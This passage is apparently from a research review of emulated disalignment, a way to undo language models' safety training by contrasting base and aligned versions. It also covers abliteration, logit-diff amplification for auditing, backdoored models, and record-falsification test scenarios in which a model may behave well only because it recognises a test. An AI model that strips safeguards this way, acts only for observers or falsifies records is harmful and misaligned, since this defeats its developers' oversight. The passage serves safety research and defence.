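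Even so, a developer that publishes a base model gains little by holding back its own aligned version if a compatible one is already public, and outsiders often publish one. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, lists public models from seven lines of development. In three of them, different organisations published the base model and the aligned version. Hugging Face trained Zephyr from Mistral-7B, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 from Llama-3.1-8B, and Nvidia trained a Nemotron model from Qwen3-8B.

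### When only the base model is public

An attacker without a compatible aligned model can still give the base model a malicious instruction or use same-model contrast. Same-model contrast produced about half of ED's average gain in the original tests, so withholding every compatible aligned model would have removed only about half of that gain.

If only the base model is released, someone with enough computing power could safety-train it to create the aligned version that the attack needs. But the same person could get a harmful model more directly by training the base model on harmful examples. Emulated disalignment therefore matters mainly for people who can run models but cannot or will not train them.

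### When only the aligned model is public

ED requires a base model. If the aligned model's own base is unavailable, an attacker could use a compatible one, such as an older base model from the same family, but the result would be a more harmful version of the older model. It should not have the newer aligned model's skills, although nobody seems to have measured this. Withholding the base version of a strong model should therefore prevent ED from exploiting that model's abilities, at least until someone reconstructs the base.

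In August 2025, OpenAI released two aligned reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, without their base versions. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta and doctoral student at Cornell Tech, published an approximate base version of the smaller one. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) reports that Morris reasoned that most of the pre-trained knowledge was still in the weights, so a little more training on ordinary web text might restore the base model's behaviour. The training took four days on eight high-end chips.

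The resulting model behaves much like a base model. It continues text without first reasoning about it, and it gives instructions that the aligned model would refuse. But some effects of alignment remain. When a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot, and it can still carry out reasoning tasks in the original chat format, though less well. Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights. Measuring that error properly would require the real base model, which OpenAI has not published.

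Errors in a reconstructed base model matter more in ED than in ordinary use, because the formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α. If the reconstruction makes a token twice as likely as it should be, ED at α = 1 gives that token four times its correct weight. Any alignment left in the reconstruction also reduces the difference between the two models, so ED has less to reverse.

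No one seems to have published a test of ED on this pair, and an attacker may have little reason to try it. The reconstructed model already answers requests that the original refuses, so most of the safety loss comes from the extra training. Someone who can do that training could instead train the original model not to refuse, as OpenAI's researchers did when they studied the risks of releasing gpt-oss.

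### Closed models that show a few probabilities

Some developers let customers see the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens without releasing any weights. Zhou and colleagues noted that GPT-4's interface showed the top five, and they left open whether that access would be enough for ED.

A short list of the likeliest tokens and their probabilities omits much of what ED needs. Suppose an aligned model receives a harmful request and its five likeliest first tokens all begin refusals, the fifth with a probability of 0.1%. The token that would begin an answer is not on the list, so the attacker knows only that its probability is at most 0.1%. If the base model gives that token 30%, safety training made it at least 300 times less likely, but the true figure could be 3,000 or 300,000. The same limit applies to every other missing token, including nonsense, so the attacker can tell which refusals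 to avoid but not how strongly training discouraged each alternative.

The attacker would also need a base model with the same vocabulary, which developers of closed models do not usually publish. The interface would have to accept a partial response from the attacker and continue it.

The leading interfaces appear to reveal less in 2026 than GPT-4's did. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that log-probabilities had been unavailable for every reasoning model since o1-preview, and that earlier models had shown at most the top 20. Another discussion, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message rejecting a request for the same reason. OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns only that the available settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

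*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that developers using Google's Vertex AI service could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives, but Google seems to have since restricted this access. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* found that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to reject requests for these probabilities. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did.

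These are mostly customers' reports about particular models, and they do not show why the companies made the changes or whether later models behave the same way. But for the models they cover, an attacker using ED would not get even the partial information that Zhou and colleagues asked about.

### What developers publish

The table lists selected open-weight releases, with sizes in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters. It omits sizes for which there is no evidence of what the developer published, so it doesn't show every size in some families. "Aligned only" means that there was no evidence of a base version, though the developer could still release one.

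| Family | Year | Versions published | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Both | 8B |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | Both | 4B, 12B |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Both | 0.6B to 14B |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Aligned only | 32B |
| Ministral 3 | 2025 | Both | 8B |
| OLMo 3 | 2025 | Both, with intermediate stages | 7B |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Aligned only | 20B, 120B |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Both | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 35B |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Both | 284B, 1.6T |
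| Qwen3.6 | 2026 | Aligned only | 27B, 35B |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Aligned only | 2.8T |
| Qwen3.8 | 2026 | Aligned only | 27B, 2.4T |

Paired releases are common among small models. *Represented but misread* compares public pairs from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo families, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Mistral's Ministral 3 collection, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions. When Alibaba's Qwen team released its four smallest Qwen3.5 models, team member Binyuan Hui announced that base versions were available too. A copy of the *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* model card on the hosting service DeepInfra also lists a base version as that model's parent.

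DeepSeek also releases both base and aligned models, but much larger ones. Its V4 collection on Hugging Face includes both versions at two sizes, and the smaller size has 284 billion parameters according to DeepSeek's model card. At one byte per parameter, the larger base model alone would take up about 1.6 terabytes of memory, and ED would need the aligned model running beside it. Few people have the hardware for that. The collection page showed about 11,400 downloads of the larger base model and 2.97 million of its aligned version, so most users evidently don't need the base model.

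Other developers of large models have stopped publishing both a base model and its aligned version, or never did so. Moonshot AI released a base version of its 48-billion-parameter Kimi-Linear, which was among the models tested in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026). But the model card for its much larger 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, describes a single post-trained model and mentions no base version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page gives download instructions for the aligned model.

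Qwen's release practice has changed within two years. In September 2025 the team cited the base model's benchmark results to promote Qwen3-Next but did not release that model. In *No base model*, ricardo-rei asked whether the team would release it later, and other users joined the request. The Qwen collection for version 3.6, from April 2026, contains only post-trained models. The Qwen team's list of releases for August adds two sizes of Qwen3.8 but no base version of either. Its largest model of November, Qwen4-Max, came without public weights, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026), though Alibaba promised to release smaller Qwen 4 models.

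*Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an Interconnects essay on the economics of open models, describes a wider trend in which fewer and fewer developers release base models. It links this to money and changing demand. Most people who adapt open models now start from one that can already reason and use tools, and fewer want to do all of the post-training themselves. The essay does not cite attacks such as ED as a reason, so any reduction in exposure looks like a side effect.

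Older pairs are still in use, however. Interconnects notes that many companies still use systems built on Llama 3, and an old base model might also be paired with a new aligned one. Qwen's model card for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model lists a vocabulary size of 248,320, as does FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 Highlights*, a copy of the card for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8. Both figures include padding (unused entries that round up the total), so the vocabularies may still differ. If they are identical, the two models could form a mixed pair like Llama-1 and Llama-2's chat version, though the knowledge would still come mainly from the smaller, older model.

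### Base models that are already partly trained to assist

A model with "base" in its name may have had more than pre-training. Qwen describes the Qwen3.5 base model as "pre-trained only", but the same model card lists its training stage as both pre-training and post-training. This could be a mistake carried over from the aligned version. Qwen also says it trained the special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, to make later fine-tuning easier. A developer who wanted a clean starting point asked Qwen whether the model had received any instruction, preference or safety training.

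The model does follow instructions unusually well. *TeochewBench* (2026) scores translations from Teochew, a Chinese language, by how closely they match reference translations. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model scored 47.98, close to its post-trained version's 51.86. The Qwen3 base model of the same size scored 3.28 and often repeated the prompt or produced fragments. These scores reflect both translation ability and instruction-following, so they cannot show what training the newer model received.

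Such a base model could make ED more effective, as Alpaca's instruction training seems to have done, or less effective if the model has also learned to refuse. Readers can't tell which applies from the release's name.

A few developers also publish the intermediate stages, which makes such differences easier to study. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes these releases as generally scarce, with OLMo a notable exception. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI published the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 published five stages, from the base model to a final alignment stage.

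Releasing intermediate versions of a model gives an attacker more pairs to choose from. Contrasting two late stages could isolate safety training better than contrasting the first and last, much as the Alpaca and Beaver pair did, but only if the earlier stage had not already taught the model to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning often includes examples of refusals, so an intermediate version may already have some safety training.

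## Can the same contrast be used to find a model's hidden faults?

Safety researchers and at least one large developer now compare two versions of a model to look for faults that training introduced or failed to remove. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare faults. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a tester needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one, yet users of a popular chatbot would see such answers every day. Exaggerating the difference between the two versions can make the fault common enough to appear within about a hundred responses. Newer methods use the exaggerated model to estimate how rare the fault is without the exaggeration, though the evidence for those estimates is still limited.

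### Amplifying what training added

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced the technique now called logit-diff amplification (LDA). Its inventors, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, take a model's logits before and after some stage of training, and sample each token from

softmax[z_after + α(z_after − z_before)]

ED samples from softmax[z_base + α(z_base − z_align)], which is LDA's formula with the two models swapped. If "before" is the base model and "after" is the aligned model, LDA exaggerates the safety training that ED reverses.

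If safety training worked, applying LDA to it should therefore mostly produce a more cautious model. LDA brings out harmful behaviour when the training stage made that behaviour more likely, which can happen unintentionally.

One example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad training data. Aranguri and McGrath thought a slightly contaminated dataset was more realistic, so they fine-tuned a small aligned Llama model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They then asked it what to do about a husband the user was fed up with. With 5% bad advice, another language model judged about 1 response in 10,000 harmful. With LDA at α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30, so a tester would need only about 90 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Across the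 mixtures, LDA made harmful responses 10 to 300 times more common, and it helped most when the bad advice was scarce.

The published samples are coherent, as expected at such a low α, and vary a lot in seriousness. One suggests getting a gun, while another only recommends befriending the husband before leaving him.

Aranguri and McGrath also tried LDA as an early warning during training. They used OLMo 2 1B and a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. They tested the model with a request for a hurtful remark to parents planning a birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. The finished model complied once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, the model still refused in all 50,000 attempts under normal sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

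This experiment used an α of 20, far above the 0.3 in the medical one, because the two versions barely differed yet. LDA's formula can also be written as z_before + (1 + α)(z_after − z_before), so an α of 20 multiplies the change so far by 21. If training moved the logits in a straight line at a steady pace, 21 times the change after 5% of training would land close to where the full run ends. Real training is less regular, and the amplified model complied more often than the finished one. The experiment tested only one request, and the finished model did get worse on it. To judge how far to trust such a warning, a developer would also need to know how often the amplified model misbehaves in ways that the finished model never does.

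The remaining case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Aranguri and McGrath took a publicly available model that someone had trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever the input contained a particular marker, and gave it ordinary user prompts without the marker. The phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses under normal sampling and 1 in 50 with α = 1. A tester could learn from this that the model had a backdoor and what it did, but not what triggered it.

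The backdoored model was an easy target in one respect, because it occasionally showed its hidden behavior without the trigger, as did a second model that was tested. A perfect backdoor would never do this. LDA can only multiply an existing difference, so if training had not changed the probability of the phrase on ordinary prompts, no value of α would bring it out.

Goodfire presents LDA as a way to detect behaviours, "not a way to measure their prevalence". LDA deliberately inflates the rate at which behaviours appear, by a factor that varies too much between models and prompts to divide out afterwards. A tester who finds a fault this way still has to find out by other means whether it matters in normal use.

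### A developer's use of LDA

Anthropic applied LDA to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes comparisons with an earlier snapshot from the same training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic wanted to make its tests more sensitive to rare behaviours and to see more clearly what had changed.

The main finding was that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more often than older versions that a scenario looked like a test when the scenario tempted it to misbehave, and that amplification made such comments still more frequent and often earlier. One such temptation is a chance to falsify records that decide whether the company will replace the model. In one scenario, the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 worked through the situation without commenting that it looked like a test, while the amplified model wrote almost immediately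 that someone seemed to have designed the scenario to pressure it.

This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. Anthropic took the result as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may represent the idea of being tested even when it doesn't mention it. The hint is weak on its own, because amplification can turn a slight preference for certain words into a frequent remark. Anthropic's staff checked more directly by suppressing internal activity associated with the idea of a test or a fictional scenario. The unmodified model never misbehaved in 100 tempting scenarios. Suppressing some kinds of this activity made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of them, but for most kinds the rate was 5% or less, and for some it was zero. Suppressing random features of the same size never caused misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any suppression.

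LDA also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, the amplified version sometimes began its reply by offering a "reality check". Anthropic had been training the model to flatter users less, and concluded from this that pushing the training too far might make the model rude.

### Reading the difference without sampling from it

Like ED, LDA produces incoherent text when the contrast is strong. Suppose fine-tuning makes the word "chocolate" 100 times likelier in the middle of an unrelated sentence, raising its probability from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. At α = 1, LDA multiplies this by another 100, giving about 1 in 1,000. An α of 2 raises it to about 1 in 10, but also magnifies every meaningless change in the probabilities of other words.

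Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid the problem by never sampling from the contrast. They run both models over the same existing text, usually ordinary web pages. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then keep the tokens that appear most often across these lists. A thousand passages of 30 tokens each are enough. The hundredfold rise of "chocolate" would stand out in such a count even though the model would almost never write the word there.

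Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had prepared for auditing exercises. Those researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. One belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. The top tokens included "chocolate" and the names of several programming languages and chemical elements. Kocher's team could connect the top tokens with at least a third of the beliefs. The beliefs that showed up varied with the text used. Spanish text, for instance, pointed to one about colour words in Spanish answers.

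An auditor can use a list of words to identify a subject to investigate, but not to determine what the model does. The word "chocolate", for example, doesn't reveal that the model adds chocolate to recipes, or why. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches, such as "Tech" with a belief about discussions of technology, would mean little to someone without that list. They partly addressed this in other experiments by giving the tokens to an AI agent that had to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent did better with the tokens than with the output of an earlier comparison method, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

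### Estimating how rare a failure is

A developer who has trained a model to avoid some failure will want to know how often it still happens. Amplification cannot measure that rate directly, but the exaggerated model's failures can be the starting point for an estimate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) develop a method for this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They cite both ED and LDA, and use the contrast in ED's direction, away from the safer model.

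Their main example is a version of Qwen3-8B that they fine-tuned to write more secure code. The model has to complete a function that compares two secret tokens. A secure comparison takes the same time whatever the tokens are. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand responses from each model typically contained no failures, so they didn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. It took a few hundred thousand responses to settle that by counting failures directly.

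To amplify failures, the method samples with the token-by-token ED formula, using the model before fine-tuning as the base model and the fine-tuned model as the aligned one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the model before fine-tuning, and values above 0 reverse the fine-tuning. ED's token-by-token shortcut introduces no error here because the method only needs a path from a model that fails often back to the two real models, and the formula reproduces both exactly.

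The locate step chooses a value of α. If α is too low, there are too few failures to count. If it is too high, almost every response fails, and the failure rate is no longer informative about the rest of the path. The right value differs between fine-tunes because the same α can change one much more than another. Labelling responses at many values would undo the reduction in labelling effort, so Reichherzer and colleagues instead measure how far the amplified model has moved from the original, using a KL divergence D. They can calculate D from the two models' probabilities without knowing which responses failed.

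To connect D with failures, they treat every response as simply a failure or a success. If failures have probability q in the original model and P in the amplified one, then

D ≈ P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

When every response fails, P is 1 and D reaches its ceiling of log(1/q), which is about 6.9 if q is 1 in 1,000. Raising α until D levels off therefore gives a rough value for q, and the formula then converts each D into a rough failure rate. These estimates are rough because the amplified model also changes in ways unrelated to failure, such as which of several correct answers it writes. Reichherzer and colleagues use the rates only to choose where to measure. They find the range of α over which the logarithm of the rate rises in a straight line and take its upper end, which was α = 4.5 in the example.

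**Estimate.** They draw 1,024 new responses at the chosen α and label them. In the example, 124 were failures. To extend the line back to the real models they also need its slope, which would normally require measurements at other values of α. But the two models' probabilities already determine how much likelier each failed response would become if α rose slightly. The average of this quantity over the failures is the slope. The estimated failure rate at any other point β is then

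P(β) = P(α\*) × exp[(β − α\*) × slope]

where α\* is the point they measured. With invented numbers, suppose 10% of responses fail at α = 4 and the slope is 2. Each step of 1 towards the real models divides the rate by about 7.4. That gives about 3 failures in 100,000 for the original model, four steps away, and about 5 in a million for the fine-tuned one, five steps away. The calculation is sensitive to the slope. At 2.2 instead of 2, the second figure would be 2.7 times lower.

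### How good are the estimates?

Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 from one-line completions and 12 from whole functions. Thirty-seven estimates were within a factor of three of the count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with some 1,000 labelled responses. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures for 30 of 49 rates from the one-line tests.

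The method also needs unlabelled responses for the scan, which brought the total for a one-line case to about 3,600 responses. A program labelled the responses in these experiments, so labelling took little effort. Needing fewer labels would matter more where a person or an expensive model has to judge each response.

The hardest cases were functions where the fine-tuned model failed differently from the original model. In one task, the original model loaded a file in a way that could run malicious code. After fine-tuning, every failing program in the direct counts used the safe loading function but did not handle an error it raised. These programs failed the benchmark's security test but were not clearly dangerous. Amplification produced almost none of them, since reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back what the fine-tuning removed. The estimate was still close for one version of the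 model, perhaps partly by luck, but was about eight times too low for a later one.

Importance sampling, an alternative, works less well in such cases. It weights each of the amplified model's failures by how likely the real model would be to write it, so a kind of failure missing from the sample contributes nothing. In another task, where none of the real failures appeared among the amplified ones, importance sampling estimated a failure rate about 75 times too low, while extending the line came within a factor of 1.3. On one-line completions, where failures take a single form, a version of importance sampling was more accurate than extending the line but used about four times as many labels.

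The 41 results exclude one pair of models because more than half of its amplified responses failed, and the method gives no estimate in that case. Without this rule, the method would have overestimated the pair's two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues disclose that they added the rule after obtaining the direct counts for this pair. If those two estimates counted as misses, the score would be 37 out of 43.

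All the tests used Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Secure code is far easier to define than a harmful conversation, and a conversation can go wrong in many more ways. The formula also doesn't guarantee the straight line seen in these tests, so a longer or more varied task could produce a curve.

The idea of extending a line back from a less safe model is slightly older. Reichherzer and colleagues credit it to Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri, who proposed logit-path extrapolation in May 2026. That method mixes a model's logits with those of a less safe variant, labels responses at several mixtures, and fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates. The mixtures stay between the two models, which works if the variant fails often. In the secure-code example both models rarely fail, so the path has to continue past the less safe one, as it does in ED. A line fitted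 to four labelled points along that longer path was typically off by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the newer method with the same number of labels. The newer method's inventors made this comparison, although they thank Pernice and Aranguri for contributing to the newer method's early development.

### Auditing with only one model

Most of these methods, like ED, need two related models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes "adversarial decoding", which partly avoids this requirement. It amplifies the logit difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference, which brings out tokens that normal sampling would almost never pick. The reference can be the model before fine-tuning, but the method also worked with a reference that had only been given a safety prompt.

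Adversarial decoding was tested on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, trained not to confess to it. It matched a method that analyses the models' weights. That method had clearly beaten earlier ones on models trained with invented documents, but it did little better than the baseline on models trained with sample conversations. *AuditBench* warns that results on one kind of training often do not carry over to another, and that its models are narrow fine-tunes with deliberately planted behaviours. A fault that emerges by accident from a long and varied training run could leave a fainter trace.

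Like same-model contrast, *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) gets both distributions from one model. At each step, its LogitTilt component runs the model once normally and once with instructions to show the behaviour under study, then favours tokens that are likely in both runs. It excludes any token that the model would hardly ever choose without those instructions. In conversations testing whether the small Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the judge's average score for the behaviour rose from 51% to 99.5%. The unmodified model assigned the resulting text about the same probability per token as its normal output. The transcripts are therefore useful examples of what could go wrong, but a long response can still be very rare even when each token is plausible.

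The method depends on the model changing its behaviour when instructed. One of the four models refused to encourage self-harm even when instructed to, which may have left LogitTilt with little contrast to use. All four had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

### Who has both models?

Developers have both versions of every model they train, including intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) that they never publish. Anthropic could compare Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot of the model, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment without its help. An outside auditor can use LDA, Diff Mining or the rate estimates on a closed model only if the developer provides full distributions from both versions. Even the one-model methods need output probabilities, which the leading commercial providers increasingly withhold.

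For open-weight models, which versions an auditor needs depends on the stage of training they want to examine. Studying the developer's safety training requires published copies of both the base and aligned models, or intermediate versions like OLMo's. Studying a later fine-tune requires only the model it started from. A hospital that adapts a downloaded chat model to its own records has the versions from before and after, so it can check what the adaptation changed even if the original developer never released a base model. The medical-advice experiment also examined a later fine-tune, since both of its models came after Llama's safety training.

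The contrast can also be used to prevent harmful outputs, not only to audit models. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that write protein sequences. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of one such model towards toxic proteins and used it in place of ED's aligned model, so the formula steers the original model away from toxins. This also requires running both models at every step.

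Anyone with enough access to audit a model by reversing its safety training also has enough access to attack it. Reichherzer and colleagues note in their ethics statement that a person able to run their method "already holds the less safe of the two models", which limits how much danger the method adds. Some concern remains because the amplified model is meant to fail more often than the less safe model, and emulated disalignment relies on the same effect.

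## What can developers do, and what would it cost?

Zhou and colleagues ask the field to reconsider open access to language models, even those with safety training, and suggest that developers of open models look for more robust ways to align them. They tested neither idea. Reconsidering open access also goes further than blocking their attack requires. ED needs both a base model and its aligned version, so a developer can block it by withholding either one. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss which to withhold.

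A defense against ED is worthwhile only if attackers can't switch to another method that is just as easy. Most of the options don't fully meet this standard. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes closest, because it also limits what other attacks can get from a model.

### Withholding the base model

Withholding the base model blocks ED unless an attacker finds or reconstructs a substitute, and it works only for future releases. It also doesn't stop abliteration, an easier attack that needs only the aligned model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this attack in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. The attacker runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the direction in which its internal activations differ between the two, and removes that direction from the weights. The calculation used 128 prompts of each kind and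 no training. Abliteration raised the share of HarmBench requests that the aligned Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 7% to 97%. The 97% somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants on every request and counted a success if any worked.

Anyone who can run ED could probably also use abliteration, and would then need to run only one model. Withholding the base model therefore prevents ED but does little to stop people from getting harmful answers.

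Publishing only the aligned model would disadvantage a fairly small group. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but list the general benefits of open weights. People can run a model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages and subjects that large companies neglect, reproduce research, audit the model independently, and depend less on a few providers. A published aligned model provides most of these benefits. It also suits most companies, which choose open-weight models for their capability, price and room for customisation, as two congressional chairmen acknowledged in a letter included in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

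Withholding the base model would hurt people who need a model from before post-training. A company that wants its own rules about what to refuse may prefer to start with the base model instead of undoing someone else's choices. Researchers and outside auditors need the base model to find out what safety training does.

A developer could reduce these losses by giving the base model only to people who register and identify themselves. Toh and Jain propose such gated downloads for models of intermediate capability. This would let legitimate research continue, but one leaked copy of the base model would give everybody access to both models again.

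### Publishing the base model alone

Withholding the aligned model instead would achieve less, because a prompted base model is already fairly harmful and same-model contrast makes it more so. On the harmful queries in the original tests, an attacker limited to same-model contrast would have reached an average harmful rate of 42%, compared with 47% for emulated disalignment.

Withholding the aligned model also has greater drawbacks. Most people want that model, and without it they would have only the base model, which answers badly and seldom refuses. Outsiders would probably publish their own aligned versions, so the developer would lose control over the safety training without preventing the attack.

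### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

ED adds no knowledge to the base model. If developers remove a dangerous subject from the pre-training data, neither model in the pair learns much about it. Reversing the safety training might then produce a model that answers questions about the subject incorrectly instead of refusing them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering against other attacks. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text on weapons-related biology. Their filter first searched every document for a list of technical terms. Documents with two or more of the terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded all of these documents, about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The filtering took less than 1% of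 the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on one version of a test of weapons-related biology. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood.

Filtering seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models also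 learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model. This matters for a paired release because a developer who filters the base model will still want to safety-train it.

A developer can go further and train the model to be bad at the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine. After every 50 steps of training on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. They then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. For their smallest model, the ratio was only 3.

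Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly a ten-thousandth of what the largest one was trained on. That ratio is more impressive than the absolute number of tokens. These counts are also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions.

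Someone with a modest budget could afford to reverse data filtering in the two cases below. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance and cost about $80 in chip time, even for the largest model. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text to train on.

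Obtaining that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the public dataset they used for their attacks, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. That dataset was also a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. Someone who wanted to teach a model dangerous biology might need expert help to assemble the text, and an attacker with that help would already have access to much of the knowledge.

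Filtering therefore works better against ED than against attacks in general. With a filtered pair, an attacker who chose ED to avoid training would have to find the right data and train on it. Nobody seems to have tested ED on a filtered pair, but the formula cannot recover a fact that neither model has learned. It could still bring out whatever the filter missed.

An attacker can also put the missing information into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models used it well. They prevented this with a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but no defence they tried worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The scrambling would probably help less against ED, because it would protect only the aligned model and ED relies mainly on the base model to write the text. But an attacker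 who has already found the right document may not need much help from a model.

Filtering makes models less useful to some legitimate users. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, removing medical documents increased the error measure on medical questions by 1.27, on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by only 0.03. A filter aimed at dangerous biology could likewise make a model less useful to biologists working on harmless subjects. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training starts, so developers cannot apply it to an existing model and would have to train a new one.

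The same methods also carry a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government or company could use them to remove historical events or unwelcome viewpoints from what a model knows. Someone who altered a public dataset could also affect models built by other developers, without those developers knowing.

### Why filtering does not stop hateful text

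Removing knowledge would do little to prevent abuse, which is mostly what the original ED experiments produced. A model can write an insult without rare facts, using ordinary words and the names of groups that appear throughout harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why their filter worked when filters for toxic text had given disappointing results. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, from propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits their finding that models another team had filtered for harmful content were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm than unfiltered ones.

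Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a cleaned collection of web pages, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They then prompted the models with text about minority groups and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the responses from 0 to 100.

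| Treatment after pre-training | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Mild steering of internal activations | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Without further treatment, the model that had seen almost no toxic text still scored 41.40, only about eight points below the other model. After treatment, it scored higher than the other model. The team's explanation is that a model that has read toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had earlier found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write it, but also worse at recognising it.

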